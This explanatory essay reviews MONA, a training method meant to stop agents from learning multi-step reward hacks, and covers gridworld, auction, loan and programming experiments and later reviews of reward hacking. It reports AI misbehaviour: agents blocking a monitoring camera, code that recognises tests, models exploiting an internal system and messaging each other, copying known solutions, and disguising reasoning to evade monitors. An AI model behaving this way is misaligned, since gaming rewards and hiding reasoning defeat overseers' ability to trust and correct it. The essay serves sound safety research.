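Farquhar and colleagues calculated the value of each state under the best policy for the intended task and used these values to provide approval. They varied the optimisation horizon from one step to the whole episode. With a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera from more starting positions.

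Adding random noise to the approval, to represent a less reliable overseer, made the one-step agent do the intended task less consistently. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

The one-step agent was sensitive to noise partly because its rewards for good and bad steps differed so little. A step towards the hole leaves the agent two steps closer than a step away, but this is worth only 0.02, while the noise in one test had a standard deviation of 0.9. High discount factors cause the same difficulty because they also shrink the gap between good and bad actions. An overseer who exaggerated the difference between useful and useless steps would probably give better guidance than one who reported exact values.

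Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. In the example above, an agent without approval that looks fewer than 6 steps ahead sees no reward, so it has no reason to push a box. One that looks 6 to 19 steps ahead pushes in one box, and one that looks 20 steps ahead blocks the camera.

The safe range is narrower if the two plans begin the same way. Suppose they share their first three steps. An agent with a 17-step horizon sets out to push in one box, but after three steps the end of the hack is only 17 steps away, so the agent switches to the hack. Only horizons from 6 to 16 are then safe. Farquhar and colleagues point out that agents can discover hacks by accident in this way, though they consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks.

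A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and more likely to hack its reward, but there are exceptions. In one small problem, an agent with a one-step horizon earns a total reward of 91, while an agent with a two-step horizon earns −91 because the option that looks better over two steps leads to a large loss on the third. Only a horizon that covers the whole episode guarantees the highest total reward.

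The researchers repeated the comparison with neural networks, averaging ten runs for each method. Heath (2026) checked their released data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* and found that ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. MONA also removed the hack from a network that already used it every time, so it can work even after the agent has discovered the hack.

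These figures come from an overseer that already had the exact right policy. Heath also tried a more realistic overseer, which learned from examples to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking. Its approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The best run had no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour. That run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack. It is therefore unclear whether longer training would produce a useful agent or bring the hacking back.

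Farquhar and colleagues also describe an auction experiment that didn't work. They expected ordinary long-horizon training to teach two bidding agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this in several ways but settled on the same competitive bidding as under MONA. Agents trained over long horizons don't always find the multi-step strategy that would earn the most reward.

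### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer might reasonably want to check a forecast by running the task forward. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications by giving each rewritten application to a separate copy of the model that did not change during training, and using the reward for that copy's decision as the approval. Nationality influenced the decisions again, although training credited each step only with its own score.

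The changed approval had reopened the path in the causal diagram. The rewritten text affected the copy's decision, which in turn affected the approval, so the trained model could earn more by influencing the copy and no longer needed to cooperate with its own later step.

They set out six ways to form approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| What the overseer does | Main drawback |
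|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Excludes plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a successful hack and rate it highly |
| Finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
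| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Excludes only hacks that the simulator can't reproduce |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real and scores the result | Recreates ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and the main experiments with language models used it.

The rule against using outcomes has the disadvantage of excluding one possible correction for flattery. Raters often prefer answers that flatter their opinions, which is a single-step hack. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed correcting this by showing raters the simulated consequences of each answer. This could help an overseer spot a flattering answer, but it could also give an agent a reason to manipulate the simulated consequences. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep outcomes out and give overseers better tools to judge each answer.

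### How it compares with a lower γ or shorter episodes

A lower γ can also prevent the camera hack. With the step counts used above, an agent should push in only one box when γ is below about 0.945. Limiting episodes to 15 steps would also work, because the episode would end before the second box arrived. Both take less work than MONA, since nobody has to judge each step.

But the designer has to know how long the hack takes, and both methods also discourage legitimate plans of the same length. If a legitimate task needed 30 steps before its first reward, an agent trained on 15-step episodes could not learn it. With MONA, the agent can work for the full 30 steps as long as the overseer recognises each one as progress.

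A large enough late reward can still outweigh the discounting from a γ between 0 and 1, while MONA gives that reward no weight unless the overseer anticipates it. The intermediate version of MONA counts rewards in full for a fixed number of steps and leaves everything after them to the overseer. This window moves forward with the agent, so the agent's plan can change partway through, a problem that an agent with a constant γ doesn't have.

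MONA assigns credit for each step separately, but the environment carries on from one step to the next without the reset that separates short episodes. An outer loop that selected agents by their total reward could therefore restore the incentive for long plans, as population-based training did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

### What the overseer's judgement can't provide

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, Farquhar and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The length penalty, rather than MONA's limit on credit, removed the incentive to do this in that task.

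The designer can limit the size of such hacks by making the steps smaller. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided it is well below the size at which a single action could do unacceptable damage. For a very capable agent, that could be a severe restriction. A step that contains an entire software release could hide far more serious hacks than a step that contains one short message.

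MONA also excludes good strategies that the overseer doesn't appreciate. An example from the MONA paper is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took the move for a mistake and later considered it brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have given it a low score. In Go, that low score would have no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, the overseer can't tell whether a baffling move with a high score is brilliant or a hack.

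The agent can also explain its plan before the overseer scores it. This could keep the overseer from giving low scores to some good strategies that would otherwise look like mistakes, but it gives the agent another way to mislead the overseer within a single step.

MONA does not guarantee how the agent will behave. Each step of a hack might look good to the overseer for legitimate reasons. An agent might also have acquired a long-term goal another way and choose an action now that commits its later self to that goal, a concern that Farquhar and colleagues trace largely to Richard Ngo's criticism of myopic training. Christiano similarly worried that an agent that predicts ratings might need internal goals to do so. He also warned that if developers search for agents with the right behaviour without understanding how they work inside, agents that earn approval in tests may not seek it elsewhere.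 He thought such a search was unlikely, but training a large neural network resembles it in this respect.

### What long agentic tasks change

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and that better monitoring should come first. They intended MONA for systems whose hacks people could no longer recognise.

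Reward hacking has since become more common, and Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that exploits now involve more steps. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one programming test. OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months before a crash revealed it. They first used the exploit to pass messages to one another and later had administrator control.

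People still detected these cases, though sometimes late, so the cases don't show that monitoring has failed in the way Farquhar and colleagues feared. They do weaken the argument that the problem is too small to be worth addressing. Monitoring can also make hacking harder to detect when developers use it to train the model. Rogero cites evidence that penalising suspicious reasoning can teach a model to disguise its reasoning and keep hacking. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to antibiotic resistance, because training against a weak monitor favours the hacks it misses.

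MONA would not necessarily have prevented the recent cases. In June 2026, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max to solve programming problems. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution, instead of working one out, in 63% of the successful attempts. An overseer who scored each command separately might well approve of looking through a project's history, since programmers do this all the time. MONA would help only if the overseer recognised that this search was a way to copy the answer.

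No laboratory appears to have announced that it trains its leading models with MONA. Training chatbots on human ratings of single replies already works in much the same way, because the rater judges one reply and the training gives the reply no credit for what happens later in the conversation. Training a model on long tasks with a single reward at the end is less like MONA, and the drawbacks of returning to step-by-step approval grow with the length of the task.

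Suppose an agent takes 200 turns of 500 tokens each to fix a piece of software. Ordinary training can run one automatic check at the end, while MONA needs a judgement for each of the 200 turns. If an AI overseer writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each turn, it produces 200,000 tokens, twice the length of the agent's run. Rereading the full history each time adds about 10 million tokens of input, though the overseer can avoid most of that by storing the text it has already processed. Grouping the turns into ten steps of 20 cuts the number of judgements to ten, but any hack that takes 20 turns or fewer may then fit within one step.

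Mistakes in approval also accumulate. An overseer that picks the right action 99% of the time will get every turn right in only 13% of 200-turn runs. Many mistakes do little harm, because the overseer can approve a correction on the next turn. Mistakes are more dangerous when they can't be undone, or when the overseer repeats them every time it sees a certain kind of action.

In long tasks, step-by-step approval also lets an overseer point out useful turns immediately. A single reward at the end gives the same credit to useful and wasted turns, so the agent may need many runs to tell them apart. MONA might therefore need fewer runs than ordinary training, which would offset some of the work of judging each step. The language-model experiments had only two steps, so they don't show whether the savings would outweigh the extra work over 200 turns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*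 (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, recommends measuring such trade-offs in conditions as close as possible to real use.

How much performance MONA loses probably depends most on how reliable the final check is. If a computer can verify a mathematical proof, training on the final result can teach the agent methods that no overseer would have approved in advance, and the proof is still correct. If the task is a policy report, the final score is somebody's judgement, which a long-horizon agent could learn to influence over many steps. MONA then loses less real performance, because the high scores it misses are less likely to reflect better work.

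A developer could also use MONA for only part of a task. Farquhar and colleagues suggest it for cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. In the loan experiment, it was enough to stop the reward for the final decision from counting towards the rewritten application, without adding any extra judgements. That worked because the model could already write a useful summary. A model that has to learn to reason through a hard problem would lose much more if the reward for the final answer no longer counted towards its reasoning, unless an overseer could judge the reasoning well enough to replace that feedback.
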